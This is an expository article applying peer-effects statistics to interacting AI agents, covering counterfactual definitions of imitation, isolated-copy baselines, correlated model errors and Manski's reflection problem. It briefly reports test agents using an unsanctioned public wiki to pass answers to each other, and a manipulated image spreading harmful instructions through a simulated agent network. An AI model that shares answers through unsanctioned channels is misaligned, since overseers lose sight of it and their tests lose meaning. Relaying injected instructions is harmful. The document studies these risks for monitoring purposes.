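# Telling imitation from shared causes among interacting AI agents

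## What would it mean for one AI agent to imitate another?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in steps, reading files or web pages, running commands, and using the results to choose what to do next. Companies now run many such agents side by side, often on the same material. When the agents begin to act alike, an outside observer can rarely tell whether they are copying one another or have some other reason. Economists, sociologists and statisticians have long faced the same problem when studying pupils, neighbours and friends, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from their research on peer effects, the influence that members of a group have on one another.

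Suppose ten coding agents work in one software repository, the shared store of a project's files. At ten o'clock, one of them gets past a failing test by making the program wait two seconds before it opens its database. This is an odd fix, and a careful programmer would look for the cause of the failure instead. By eleven, all ten have added the same two-second pause to their own parts of the code.

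*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) starts from a question that parents ask, "If your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" It gives six reasons why a boy named Ian might jump when his friend Joey does, and each has a counterpart in the repository.

1. Joey's example inspired Ian. A second agent reads the first agent's change and does likewise.
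2. Joey infected Ian with a parasite that suppresses the fear of falling. The first agent leaves a line in a shared notes file advising delays over retries, and agents that load the file arrive at the pause without having seen one.
3. The boys became friends because both like jumping off bridges. The operator (the person or firm that runs the agents) chose these ten because each had used such pauses in earlier projects.
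4. They met in a thrill-seekers' club with a public list of members. A scheduler grouped the agents by a role on record, say database specialist, and the instructions for that role favour pauses.
5. They met through a love of roller-coasters, and an unrecorded taste for thrills lies behind that and the jumping. The scheduler grouped the agents by speed, and the fast ones happen to run on a version of the model, which nobody logged, that tends to insert pauses.
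6. Both are on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, and jumping is safer than staying while it tears itself apart. An update at ten o'clock slowed every database connection, and a pause is the cheapest cure.

Among people, the sixth reason requires a disaster. Among agents, something like it is normal, since all ten may run on the same model under the same instructions. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a real case. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 copies of the company's model Claude to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, in one shared repository. While there were many separate tests to pass, the agents picked different ones. Then they had to compile the Linux kernel, a single large job, and every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini kept the repository shared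 but changed the task. A new script compiled most of the kernel's files with an established compiler and only the rest with the agents' compiler. The files were split at random, so different agents met different bugs and could work in parallel again. This was a practical fix with no comparison group, but it points to the task as the cause, because the agents could still copy one another through the shared repository.

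### A definition by counterfactual

Imitation is better defined by what caused an agent's action than by the action's resemblance to a peer's. Peer influence is any change in what an agent does that is due to what another agent did or wrote. It is present if the agent would have acted differently had its peer acted differently, with all else fixed. Imitation, or copying, is peer influence that moves the agent towards doing what its peer did. An agent that sees the pause, dislikes it and writes a retry loop instead is responding to its peer without imitating it.

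The first two reasons on the list pass this test. Even the agent that only read the notes file would have done something else had its peer not written there. Reasons three to five are forms of sorting, in which agents that are already alike end up in contact, by their own choice or by assignment. Network researchers call this homophily. The sixth is a shared condition, a cause that acts on several agents at once without passing through a peer's action. If the first agent had slowed the database, the other nine pauses would trace back to a peer and would count as influence, though perhaps nobody would call that copying in the everyday sense. The definition also doesn't depend on motive. Manski (2000) observes in *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions* that one person may imitate another because they want to act alike or because they believe the other knows more.

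Statisticians put the counterfactual question in terms of potential outcomes. Y(1) is what an agent would do if its peer used the pause, and Y(0) is what it would do if the peer did not. The effect of the peer is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of the two happens on any one occasion, so nobody can observe the difference directly. A language model can also produce different outputs from the same text, so it is more sensible to compare rates over many runs. If an agent inserts the pause in 80% of runs after seeing a peer do it and in 30% of runs without seeing a peer do it, the effect is 50 percentage points. The 30% is the agent's habit rate, which is how often it produces a behaviour when it has not seen any peer do so.

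*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) comes close to showing both outcomes. The researchers gave coding agents the same task more than once and changed only the code already in the repository. In one part of the study, with 20 pairs of tasks from five real C and C++ projects, they removed a section of code that had contained a known memory-safety flaw, and the agent had to write it afresh from a short description. Similar code elsewhere in the project was less secure in one version of the task than in the other, and the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4% lower in that version. In the other part, 96 tasks asked for a new web application in a repository that already held finished, unrelated ones. When the existing applications were insecure, the share of new applications that were correct and secure fell by 3.4% on average.

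The two figures differ tenfold partly because the settings differ and partly because the larger one compares a bad example with a good one, while the smaller compares a bad example with none. "Had its peer acted differently" doesn't specify what the peer would have done instead, so any estimate of imitation needs a stated alternative. Sun and colleagues also asked the agents to explain their insecure choices, and in 76.5% of cases the agents attributed them to following other code. That fits the main result, though an agent's account of its own reasons is weaker evidence than the comparison between repositories. No live peer took part, so the experiment shows how agents respond to code they find, whoever wrote it.

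People who watch agents in ordinary use seldom have matched runs of this kind. They have a log of who wrote what and when, and very different histories can produce the same log. In one history, the habit rate for the pause is 100%: each agent would have inserted it alone on reaching the failing test, and they reached it at different times. In another, the habit rate is 1%, the first agent hit on the pause by chance, and nine others copied it. The effect of peers is zero in the first history and may be close to 100 percentage points in the second. An effect is identified when the available data, together with stated assumptions, are compatible with only one value of it. The effect of peers is not identified here, and a longer log from the same repository would not change that. Logs from other repositories might, if agents there had settled on other fixes, but only on the assumption that no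 local condition, such as a different database, produced those fixes.

Researchers have several ways to get information that the log lacks. An isolated control runs the same agents on the same task without any contact between them, to estimate the habit rate. Replay means running an agent again from a saved context (the text it had at that moment) after changing or deleting a peer's message. Nobody can do this with a person, and Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, count it among the main advantages of studying AI agents, though they note that it only approximates the counterfactual. Where neither method is possible, an observer may look for an instrument, which is a variable that changes the peers' behaviour and can affect the agent studied only through that behaviour. A fault in a tool that only the first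 agent uses might qualify.

### Manski's three effects

Much of the research on peer effects relies on the economist Charles Manski's distinction between three kinds of effect. *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1991) illustrates them with a teenager deciding whether to leave school early. An endogenous effect exists if the decision varies with how many schoolmates leave; Manski lists "imitation", "contagion" and "herd behavior" among its common names. A contextual effect exists if the decision varies with the schoolmates' background traits, such as their families' income. With correlated effects, pupils in one school act alike because they have the same teachers or come from similar homes, not because they influence each other.

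For the coding agents, an endogenous effect means that an agent inserts the pause because its peers did. A contextual effect means that it does so because of its peers' traits, such as the model they run on or their role as senior engineers. Correlated effects cover both shared conditions and sorting. Economists often represent these effects with a linear-in-means model, in which an agent's behaviour depends linearly on its own traits, its peers' average behaviour and its peers' average traits. The effects are hard to separate using data on behaviour alone.

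Contextual effects have fewer channels among agents than among pupils. A schoolmate's background can affect a pupil in many ways, including through parents who help out at the school. A peer's model or role can affect an agent only through what its operator's software or the peer shows it, such as a name, a job title or a line in the instructions. In *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025), agents answer a question, see another agent's answer and may then revise their own. In the simplest set-up, both agents had the same model and persona, yet their revisions still depended on whether an answer came from themselves or from the peer. An operator can remove that cue by stripping out such labels, as the paper proposes to do by anonymising the debate. The peer's model will still shape how the peer writes, but that influence works through the peer's behaviour and is therefore endogenous.

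### What agents can see and what they have in common

Exposure is what an agent could see of its peers' behaviour before it acted. It comes through messages, feeds of recent activity, shared files, and memory, meaning stored notes that an agent loads in a later session. Agents can be exposed to one another even without a messaging system. Carlini's compiler agents had none, but they could read one another's code, the small text files each used to claim a task, and running notes on failed approaches.

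A channel also doesn't need an operator's consent. In June 2026, thousands of agents that OpenAI was testing found that they could edit a small public wiki, and they used it to pass on answers. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, could reconstruct what each agent was exposed to because the wiki offered only two places to look: the page the agent was editing and a list of the latest edits. Nobody logged what the agents read, so exposure shows only what an agent had the chance to copy. The same record also shows the agents' habits. On pages where earlier writers had used only the lower-case "confirmed", agents still wrote "CONFIRMED" 14% of the time, which De Marzo and colleagues interpret as what the agents would have written anyway.

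Agents may share a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, as well as a prompt, tools, a task and an operator. Any of these can change for all the agents at once, so an update from the model's developer can look in a log like behaviour spreading from one agent to another. Buying models from several developers removes only some of these shared conditions. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models, because few organisations can afford to train the best ones, and note that the training data of different models overlap heavily.

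Some shared conditions lie outside the agents. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (2026) is about how faults spread between unfinished changes that many agents keep open in one repository. Failures would also rise together if the agents produced more changes than reviewers could check properly, even if no faults spread. The paper treats spread and overload as rival explanations that predict the same increase.

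### Why the difference matters

Shalizi and Thomas remark that restraining Joey protects Ian only if there is contagion. In the repository, hiding the agents' changes from one another would stop the pause from spreading by copying, but agents could still add it because the database is slow or because their model tends to insert pauses. The risk literature treats these as separate problems. Hammond and colleagues list the propagation of errors separately from correlated failures, and *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, distinguishes conformity among interacting agents from "monoculture collapse", in which agents with the same weaknesses fail together.

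When agents do influence one another, a small change to one can have large effects across the group. Hammond and colleagues recount an experiment in which one manipulated image spread harmful instructions across a simulated network of up to a million agents through their routine exchanges. Cutting channels early would be the obvious defence. Influence can also spread improvements. In Manski's example, a school tutors some of its pupils. If achievement rises with the average achievement of schoolmates, the untutored pupils gain as well, and their progress further helps the tutored ones. Contextual and correlated effects produce no such feedback. By the same reasoning, an operator who corrects one agent can expect the others to improve only if its behaviour influences theirs.

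Agreement is also weaker evidence when the agents are not independent. Suppose three agents review a piece of code and each misses a certain flaw one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand. If the second and third repeat the first one's verdict, or if all three never confer but have the same blind spot, they all miss it one time in ten. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that a failure caused by a shared blind spot looks to a human supervisor like successful corroboration. Having the agents review the code separately prevents the repetition but doesn't remove the blind spot.

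Copying does not have to make a group worse informed if agents copy the right peers. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) compared kinds of agents in a game where they searched a space for the highest payoff. Among agents that followed either of two standard statistical search rules, those that copied more also earned more, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. The correlation was only 0.25 for agents built on a language model, which copied more often than any other kind. These agents also tended to start from the same point, and copying did not cause that similarity. In such a group, a choice's popularity is weak evidence of its quality.

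Researchers face the same problem when they count their evidence, because they often create many agents from one model and treat each as a separate observation. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, argue that once the copies have talked to one another, the whole population is a single observation. In their main analysis, they counted each of their eight-agent groups as one observation.

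## How alike do AI agents act when they cannot see each other?

Copies of one language model can agree almost perfectly without communicating. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. Copies with the same weights and prompt draw from the same probabilities. If a model inserts the two-second pause in 90% of its runs, two copies in separate repositories will both insert it 81% of the time, and ten copies will all insert it about 35% of the time.

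### Copies of one model

Habit rates are often high. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which students drew 50 separate answers to each question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. On a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, the most common answer took 76% of the draws on average for the smallest model and 89% for the largest. These shares are habit rates because the model produced each answer without access to the others. Even when at least 80% of the largest model's draws agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Ding suspects that fine-tuning may concentrate probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but did not test this. Fine-tuning is the later stage of training in which developers adjust a model, often using people's ratings of its answers.

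The best evidence on how copies resemble each other comes from questions that call for a rough estimate of some quantity. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers to 529 such questions from 15 models, all before any communication. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means an estimate ten times too high, and split each error into three parts:

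error = μ + c + u

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, c is the further error shared by all its answers to one question, and u is the remaining error specific to a single answer. Across questions, the errors of two copies of a model had a typical correlation of 0.906. After the researchers subtracted the average error for the question and the run, the correlation was between −0.010 and +0.032. The copies made similar errors because each question shifted all their answers in the same direction, but within a given question they behaved like independent draws.

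So a habit rate has to be measured separately for each task. Suppose a model inserts the pause in every run on half of its tasks and in no run on the other half. Two isolated copies given the same task will always match, but a prediction based on the model's average habit rate of 50% would have them matching only half the time.

A shared prompt can also make independent agents appear to influence each other. Some of the models answered under two versions of the prompt, with every member of a team given the same version. When Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted only each question's average over all runs, teammates' errors correlated at up to 0.65, although no teammate had seen another's answer. An operator who rewrites the instructions between batches of agents could easily mistake such a correlation for influence within the batches.

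Even random numbers can be a shared condition. A computer generates them from a starting value called a seed, and two draws with the same seed receive the same sequence. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, had single models answer a set of questions many times. In 12 runs where every answer had its own seed, Ali detected no groups of questions that models got right or wrong together, though the test could have missed small groups. Such groups appeared in all three runs where the questions in each pass shared a seed or a set of worked examples. With shared examples, one model copied their answer letters. Isolated runs therefore need separate seeds, and they should share a prompt only where the live agents do.

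### Models from different companies

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how similar the errors of models from different companies are, using three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, Hugging Face's and Stanford University's Helm. For the third, the researchers had models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and rated a subset by hand for comparison. Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so for the leaderboards the researchers counted only questions that both models got wrong. For the résumés, they calculated the difference between each model's rating and the researchers' rating, then correlated these differences across models.

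They then ran regressions to estimate how a pair's agreement varied with each characteristic while the others stayed fixed.

| | Hugging Face | Helm | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 | 20 |
| Questions or résumé–job pairs | 12,032 | 14,042 | 1,800 |
| Average agreement when both err | 42.3% | 60% | (correlation used) |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33.3% | (none) |
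| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points | +0.021, not distinguishable from zero |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data | no data |
| One model more accurate by one standard deviation | about +1.4 points | about +5.5 points | +0.015 to +0.028 |

On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both missed, so the company name made little difference. Accuracy mattered more, and agreement rose further when both models were accurate. The regressions accounted for 34% to 61% of the variation between pairs, but they show only associations, and a company name is a poor guide to how a model was made. For example, one model from Google and one from the firm Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

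*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar pattern among models that judge which of two answers is better. On one benchmark, the errors of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The average correlation between leading models and models with publicly released weights was only 0.07. The experiment does not show why, but combining leading models seems to add little independence, even when they come from different providers.

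People often guess that agents act alike because their training text overlaps. Economists and computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when models that share components, such as training data, tend to fail on the same inputs. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) separates two reasons for such failures in a mathematical theory of simple yes-or-no classifiers. An error may come from random choices during training, and training again on the same data can then correct it. Or the data may lack the cases that matter. If one case in a thousand belongs to some rare group, a sample of a thousand cases misses the group about 37% of the time, and every model trained on that sample is then likely to fail on that group. Language models are much more complicated, but the second mechanism depends only on what everyone's data leave out, whoever trains the model.

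AI models seem to make similar errors when forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions that had already been settled. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Errors correlated at 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82 for the three pairs of models. For comparison, Spiro cites earlier research that puts the correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the average correlation between models. Spiro suggests overlapping text, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture as causes, but does not separate their effects.

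These correlations are hard to interpret because both errors contain the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters ignore the questions and each independently pick a random number between 0 and 1. If half the questions resolve to yes, the outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each forecast a variance of 1/12. Each error then has a variance of 1/3, and the shared outcome gives the two errors a covariance of 1/4. Their correlation is 0.75, even though the forecasters share no knowledge. The real models forecast far better than random numbers, so the right baseline for them is neither 0.75 nor zero. The human figures come from another study, so they don't establish the baseline either. All three models leaned towards yes on average, which is evidence of a common bias that doesn't depend on the correlation.

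### When a wrong answer is tempting

The 60% on Helm raises the same difficulty. Its questions have four options, three of them wrong. If two models both answered wrongly and each picked a wrong option at random, they would agree a third of the time. But some wrong options are more plausible than others. If both models independently choose the three wrong options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, they agree with probability p₁² + p₂² + p₃².

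| How wrong answers divide among the three options | Agreement between independent models | Apparent excess over one third |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 33% | 0 points |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 44% | 11 points |
| 75%, 12.5%, 12.5% | 59% | 26 points |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 82% | 48 points |

If three quarters of the wrong answers to a question typically went to one option, independent models would show nearly all the agreement that Kim and colleagues found. They acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Some wrong options do seem to be strongly tempting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because one option was attractive.

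The same calculation can also give low agreement. Suppose one model gives 80% of its wrong answers to option B and 10% to each of the other two, while a second model favours option C to the same degree. Their wrong answers match only 17% of the time, well below a third. High agreement therefore shows that the models favour the same wrong options, but it doesn't show whether they learned to do so from the same text or whether those options would tempt anybody.

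Models that cannot see each other also write similar free text. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. For a single model, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two models from the same developer wrote the same motto for a social media page. Answers to unrelated prompts score only 0.1 to 0.2.

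Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, sought a fairer comparison by using pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Neither group had a sample of human answers to compare, and people have long compared time to a river too.

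### The choice of null model

All these comparisons use a null model, which describes how much agreement to expect if the models answered independently. In one null model, wrong options are picked at random. A better one accounts for which options are tempting. Tieman and Markou (2026) built one of this kind for 38 models on ten benchmarks in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question coincide.

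They mainly wanted to know whether some pairs agree more than others for reasons that carry over between tasks. They measured how differently two models write by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts. Compression saves space by exploiting repeated patterns, so compressing two texts together saves more if they follow similar patterns. The researchers adjusted for how often each character occurs by repeating the procedure on scrambled answers. Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers on the benchmarks, even after controls for accuracy and similarity in meaning. The rank correlation was −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122, and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. From the most similar pairs to the least similar, agreement above the null fell from 0.167 to 0.086 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The association is modest and does not establish what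 made the models alike, but it shows that pairs with no contact can differ a good deal in how often they give the same wrong answers.

A null model estimated from other models has a cost, however. If all 38 models fall for an option because they all read the same misleading text, the estimate treats that as the option's normal appeal. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how far this can go. They returned to the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, and added the difficulty of each question to the null model. Their tool was item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It gives the probability that model j answers item i correctly as

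P(correct) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the item is, a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the sum into a probability. To keep track of which mistakes occurred, the researchers treated every answer option as an item. They then correlated what the formula failed to predict for each pair of models. With d fixed at zero, most pairs showed strong excess agreement. With d free to vary, the excess shrank sharply, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

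A second experiment gives reason to doubt that the models agreed only because they found the same questions hard. When Jo and colleagues fitted the same null model to OpenAI's models alone, the excess agreement among them could not be distinguished from noise, but it reappeared as other companies' models were added. The null model estimates a question's difficulty from the answers it is fitted to, so a question that every OpenAI model misses looks hard until another company's model gets it right. Excess agreement is therefore hardest to detect among similar models, where one would expect the most of it.

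They also prove that this has no natural stopping point. For any pattern of right and wrong answers among m models, there is a null model with at most 2ᵐ types of question under which the models are independent. If every possible combination of successes and failures gets its own type of question, no agreement remains to explain. Jo and colleagues advise analysts to decide on theoretical grounds what the null model may explain away, and then to check several reasonable versions. They still concluded that the Hugging Face data showed some monoculture, because the models clustered by developer, not subject.

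### Isolated copies as the baseline

Someone studying monoculture faces a hard choice about whether the null model should include shared training, since shared training may be what they are investigating. The choice is easier for someone studying copying, because the null model should include everything that makes agents agree without contact, such as a common blind spot, a tempting option or an obvious fix. A control that runs the agents in use, isolated from each other, includes these causes automatically, so nobody needs to list them or write a formula for them.

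A second advantage of isolated runs is that they fix the expected agreement using data that copying cannot have affected. An analyst who instead fits difficulty to the answers of interacting agents risks attributing copying to the task. If nine agents copy the tenth agent's pause, a flexible formula will classify the failing test as a task on which agents naturally insert pauses. By the theorem of Jo and colleagues, a sufficiently flexible formula can always do this. Fortuna and Bertalanič's results support using isolated runs, because their separate draws on the same question under the same prompt behaved independently.

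For the ten coding agents, an operator could run the model alone on the failing test 100 times and count the runs in which it inserts a pause. If the count were 30, two isolated agents would both insert the pause 9% of the time and both omit it 49% of the time, so they would match in 58% of cases. All ten would insert it about six times in a million. A count of 30 in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 39%, but even at that rate all ten isolated agents would insert the pause only about once in 12,000 trials. If the count were 95, all ten would insert it about 60% of the time, and unanimity would be almost no evidence of copying.

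Where agents differ in model, role or instructions, each kind needs its own habit rates. Multiplying two kinds' rates for each behaviour and adding the products gives the expected agreement between them. Measuring the rates of rare behaviours takes many runs, because a behaviour that never appears in 100 runs could still have a habit rate as high as 3%.

Very common behaviours are poor tests of imitation for a different reason. They have little room to become more common. In Schaeffer and colleagues' sample of 750 metaphors for time from 15 models, 80.5% used a river, so showing an agent someone else's river metaphor could raise that rate by at most 19.5 percentage points. A sculptor appeared in 18.4%, which leaves far more room for an increase.

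Agents that work for hours in a shared place are harder to isolate. An agent working alone in a repository will run into bugs that its peers would have fixed, so removing the peers also changes the task. An empty message feed may also change what the agent does. The operator has to decide what the isolated agent should find instead, perhaps the same files with the pause removed, and the habit rate will depend on that decision.

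The safest course is to run the isolated agents at the same time as the others and to record the exact version of the model. If the database slowed down at ten o'clock, isolated runs on a fast database the following week would give too low a habit rate, and the difference would look like copying. The student runs that Ding analysed had no record of the version, so Ding repeated part of the comparison with known versions on 48 questions. The average agreement was the same as before, at 0.89 for the largest model and 0.82 for the mid-sized one.

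## Why can a group's average behaviour not reveal imitation?

An operator without isolated runs may still have records from many repositories, and could check whether agents add more pauses where their peers add many, which they almost certainly do. Manski showed that this pattern is compatible with both strong imitation and no imitation, even when the observer knows who belongs to which group and no hidden condition affects any of them.

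A group's average behaviour reflects the behaviour of its members, so the two move together, but that alone doesn't show that the average influences anyone. Manski called this the reflection problem.

### The algebra

Suppose each agent's task list contains some database tests, and agents with more of them tend to add more pauses. Let yᵢ be the number of pauses agent i adds in a day and xᵢ the number of database tests on its list. The linear-in-means model is then

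yᵢ = a + h xᵢ + b ȳ + c x̄ + eᵢ

where ȳ and x̄ are the group's averages and eᵢ is chance variation that averages zero. The effect of an agent's own tests is h. Imitation is b, the endogenous effect. The contextual effect is c, and here it could arise because peers with many database tests slow the database down for everyone, whether or not they add pauses themselves.

In a large group the chance variation cancels out, so averaging both sides gives

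ȳ = a + (h + c) x̄ + b ȳ

and, as long as b is below 1,

ȳ = [a + (h + c) x̄] / (1 − b)

Putting this back into the first equation removes ȳ from the right-hand side:

yᵢ = a/(1 − b) + h xᵢ + [(bh + c)/(1 − b)] x̄ + eᵢ

A regression of pauses on an agent's own tests and the group's average tests can estimate the three coefficients in this last equation, but the model has four unknowns. The regression gives the intercept, h and the combination (bh + c)/(1 − b), and many pairs of b and c produce the same combination. Adding ȳ to the regression doesn't help, because ȳ is an exact linear function of x̄.

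With a = 0 and h = 1, for example, all of these pairs fit equally well:

| | b | c | (b + c)/(1 − b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to peers' traits only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Some of each | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Imitation only | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Strong imitation, partly offset | 0.75 | −0.5 | 1 |

In every row, yᵢ = xᵢ + x̄ + eᵢ. Take a repository where agents have six database tests on average. An agent with four tests will add about ten pauses, four of them because of its own tests. If agents only imitate, the other six come from matching half the group's average of 12. If agents only respond to their peers' workload, the other six come from the slower database. The group's average is 12 in both cases.

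A model that fits the old data perfectly can still predict the wrong result when something changes, because the two explanations then predict different averages. Suppose the operator improves the instructions so that each database test leads an agent to add only half a pause, which lowers h from 1 to 0.5. The average falls from 12 to 6 if agents imitate, but only to 9 if they respond to workload. Manski makes the same point about a school reform that changes how much pupils gain from what they knew on entering school.

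Small groups are a little different because chance variation doesn't average out. If agents imitate, one agent's accidental extra pause will spread, and members will resemble each other more than their workloads predict. But hidden conditions produce the same kind of resemblance, so it is evidence of imitation only if there are no such conditions.

The regression can still show that something about the peers matters. If the coefficient on x̄ differs from zero and there is no hidden condition, b and c can't both be zero. An observer who also knows that c = 0 can solve for b, which is 0.5 in the example. Assuming c = 0 is often easier to defend for agents than for pupils, but the assumption fails if the peers' workload slows a shared database.

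The trait x must also vary enough. Manski proves that, even with c = 0, b is not identified if all members of a group have the same x, or if every group has the same average x. The trait must therefore be "moderately" related to group membership. An operator who runs ten copies of one model with the same prompt and task list gives all members of a group the same x, and one who deals out tasks evenly across repositories gives every group the same average x. Instruments don't remove this difficulty. *The Use of Instrumental Variables in Peer Effects Models* (2019) notes that if researchers use the peers' average of some trait as an instrument for their average behaviour, the trait must vary both within and between groups.

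### Hidden conditions and the wrong peers

So far every group has differed only in x. Now let each repository also have its own database speed, which nobody recorded, and let s be the number of extra pauses a slow database causes each agent to add:

yᵢ = a + h xᵢ + b ȳ + c x̄ + s + eᵢ

Suppose a, b and c are zero and h is 1, so peers have no effect of any kind. If the slow databases happen to be in the repositories with the most database tests, s may rise one for one with x̄. Then yᵢ = xᵢ + x̄ + eᵢ, the same equation as before.

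If s is unrelated to x̄, the shock can look like imitation in another way. Suppose every repository has the same average workload. The average number of pauses is then ȳ = x̄ + s, and substituting for s gives yᵢ = xᵢ − x̄ + ȳ + eᵢ. Regressing yᵢ on ȳ gives a coefficient of 1, as if each agent paused one more time whenever the group's average rose by one.

An observer can also choose the wrong peers. Manski shows that people's behaviour alone can't reveal whom they compare themselves with. For example, a researcher might have data on pupils' achievement, ability and ethnicity. If the researcher assumes that pupils compare themselves with others of the same ability and ethnicity, the data will always be consistent with pupils following that group's average and ability having no direct effect. If the researcher instead assumes that pupils compare themselves with everyone of the same ethnicity,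 and that ability and ethnicity may both affect achievement directly, the same data can be consistent with no peer influence.

Manski also complains that empirical researchers never check whether people observe the average they supposedly follow. This is much easier to check for AI agents, because their logs can record what each one read. An agent can't follow the average of files that never entered its context, so the logs can rule out many candidate groups, but they can't rule out the slow database as a shared cause.

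### The social multiplier

Imitation makes groups more sensitive to outside changes than isolated agents would be. Suppose b = 0.5 and a new tool makes every agent add one more pause on its own account. Each agent sees its peers' extra pause and adds another half, then sees that half and adds a quarter, and so on. The total is

1 + b + b² + b³ + … = 1/(1 − b)

which is 2 when b = 0.5. Economists call this the social multiplier.

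Glaeser, Sacerdote and Scheinkman (2002), in *The Social Multiplier*, estimate the multiplier by running the same regression on individuals and on group averages, then dividing the group coefficient by the individual one. In small groups, this ratio is slightly below 1/(1 − b). For ten agents with b = 0.5, their formula gives 1.9 rather than 2. They note that large multipliers tend to require a b of about a third or more.

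Their best data come from Dartmouth College, which assigned roommates at random. They found a multiplier for social group membership of 1.4 among the about eight students on a floor and 2.2 among the about 28 in a dormitory. For crime, where nobody assigned people to places, the multiplier was 1.7 for counties, 2.8 for states and 8.2 for the whole United States. Taken literally, the last figure implies that b is 0.88. Glaeser and colleagues say they don't necessarily believe that interactions are that strong, and suggest that people's non-random sorting into areas may explain some of the difference between levels.

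A high multiplier is also weak evidence of copying because the multiplier still exceeds 1 when people respond only to their peers' traits, which creates no feedback. With h = 1, the multiplier is then 1 + c, so c = 1 gives a multiplier of 2, the same as copying with b = 0.5. Very large multipliers are harder to reach through responses to traits, and Glaeser and colleagues count this as a real difference between the two kinds of influence.

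Hidden conditions can produce a high ratio even when agents do not influence one another. In the earlier example, slow databases cause one extra pause for each additional test in the repository's average workload. If a tenth of the variation in workload lies between repositories, the regression on individual agents gives a coefficient of 1.1 and the regression on group averages gives 2, so the apparent multiplier is 1.8.

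### Correlations that arithmetic guarantees

Some regressions would find a "peer effect" in any data. *The perils of peer effects* (Angrist, 2014) calls it "vacuous" to regress people's outcomes on their group's average outcome with no other variables. If the average includes the person, the coefficient is always 1. Suppose the two agents in one repository add 1 and 3 pauses, and the two in another add 5 and 7. The group averages are 2 and 6. From the first repository to the second, the group average and the typical member's count both rise by 4, so the slope is 1. Any other four numbers would also give a slope of 1, as long as the two averages differed.

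Researchers usually leave the person out of the average. The coefficient then depends only on the size of the group and on the intraclass correlation, which measures how much more alike two members of one group are than two people from different groups. For groups of n with intraclass correlation ρ, the coefficient in a large sample is

ρ(n − 1) / [1 + (n − 2)ρ]

With ten agents and ρ = 0.2, the coefficient is 0.69. Even with ρ = 0.05, it is 0.32. So a shared condition that accounts for only a twentieth of the variation in pauses is enough to make agents appear to close about a third of any gap between themselves and their peers. The coefficient is much larger than the correlation because averaging over nine peers removes most of their individual noise and leaves the shared part.

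Leaving an agent out of its group's average can also bias the estimate in the opposite direction. If a scheduler draws a group from a fixed pool, an agent with an unusually high habit rate has possible peers whose average rate is slightly below the pool's, because the agent cannot be its own peer. In small pools, this creates a negative correlation between agents and their peers even under random assignment.

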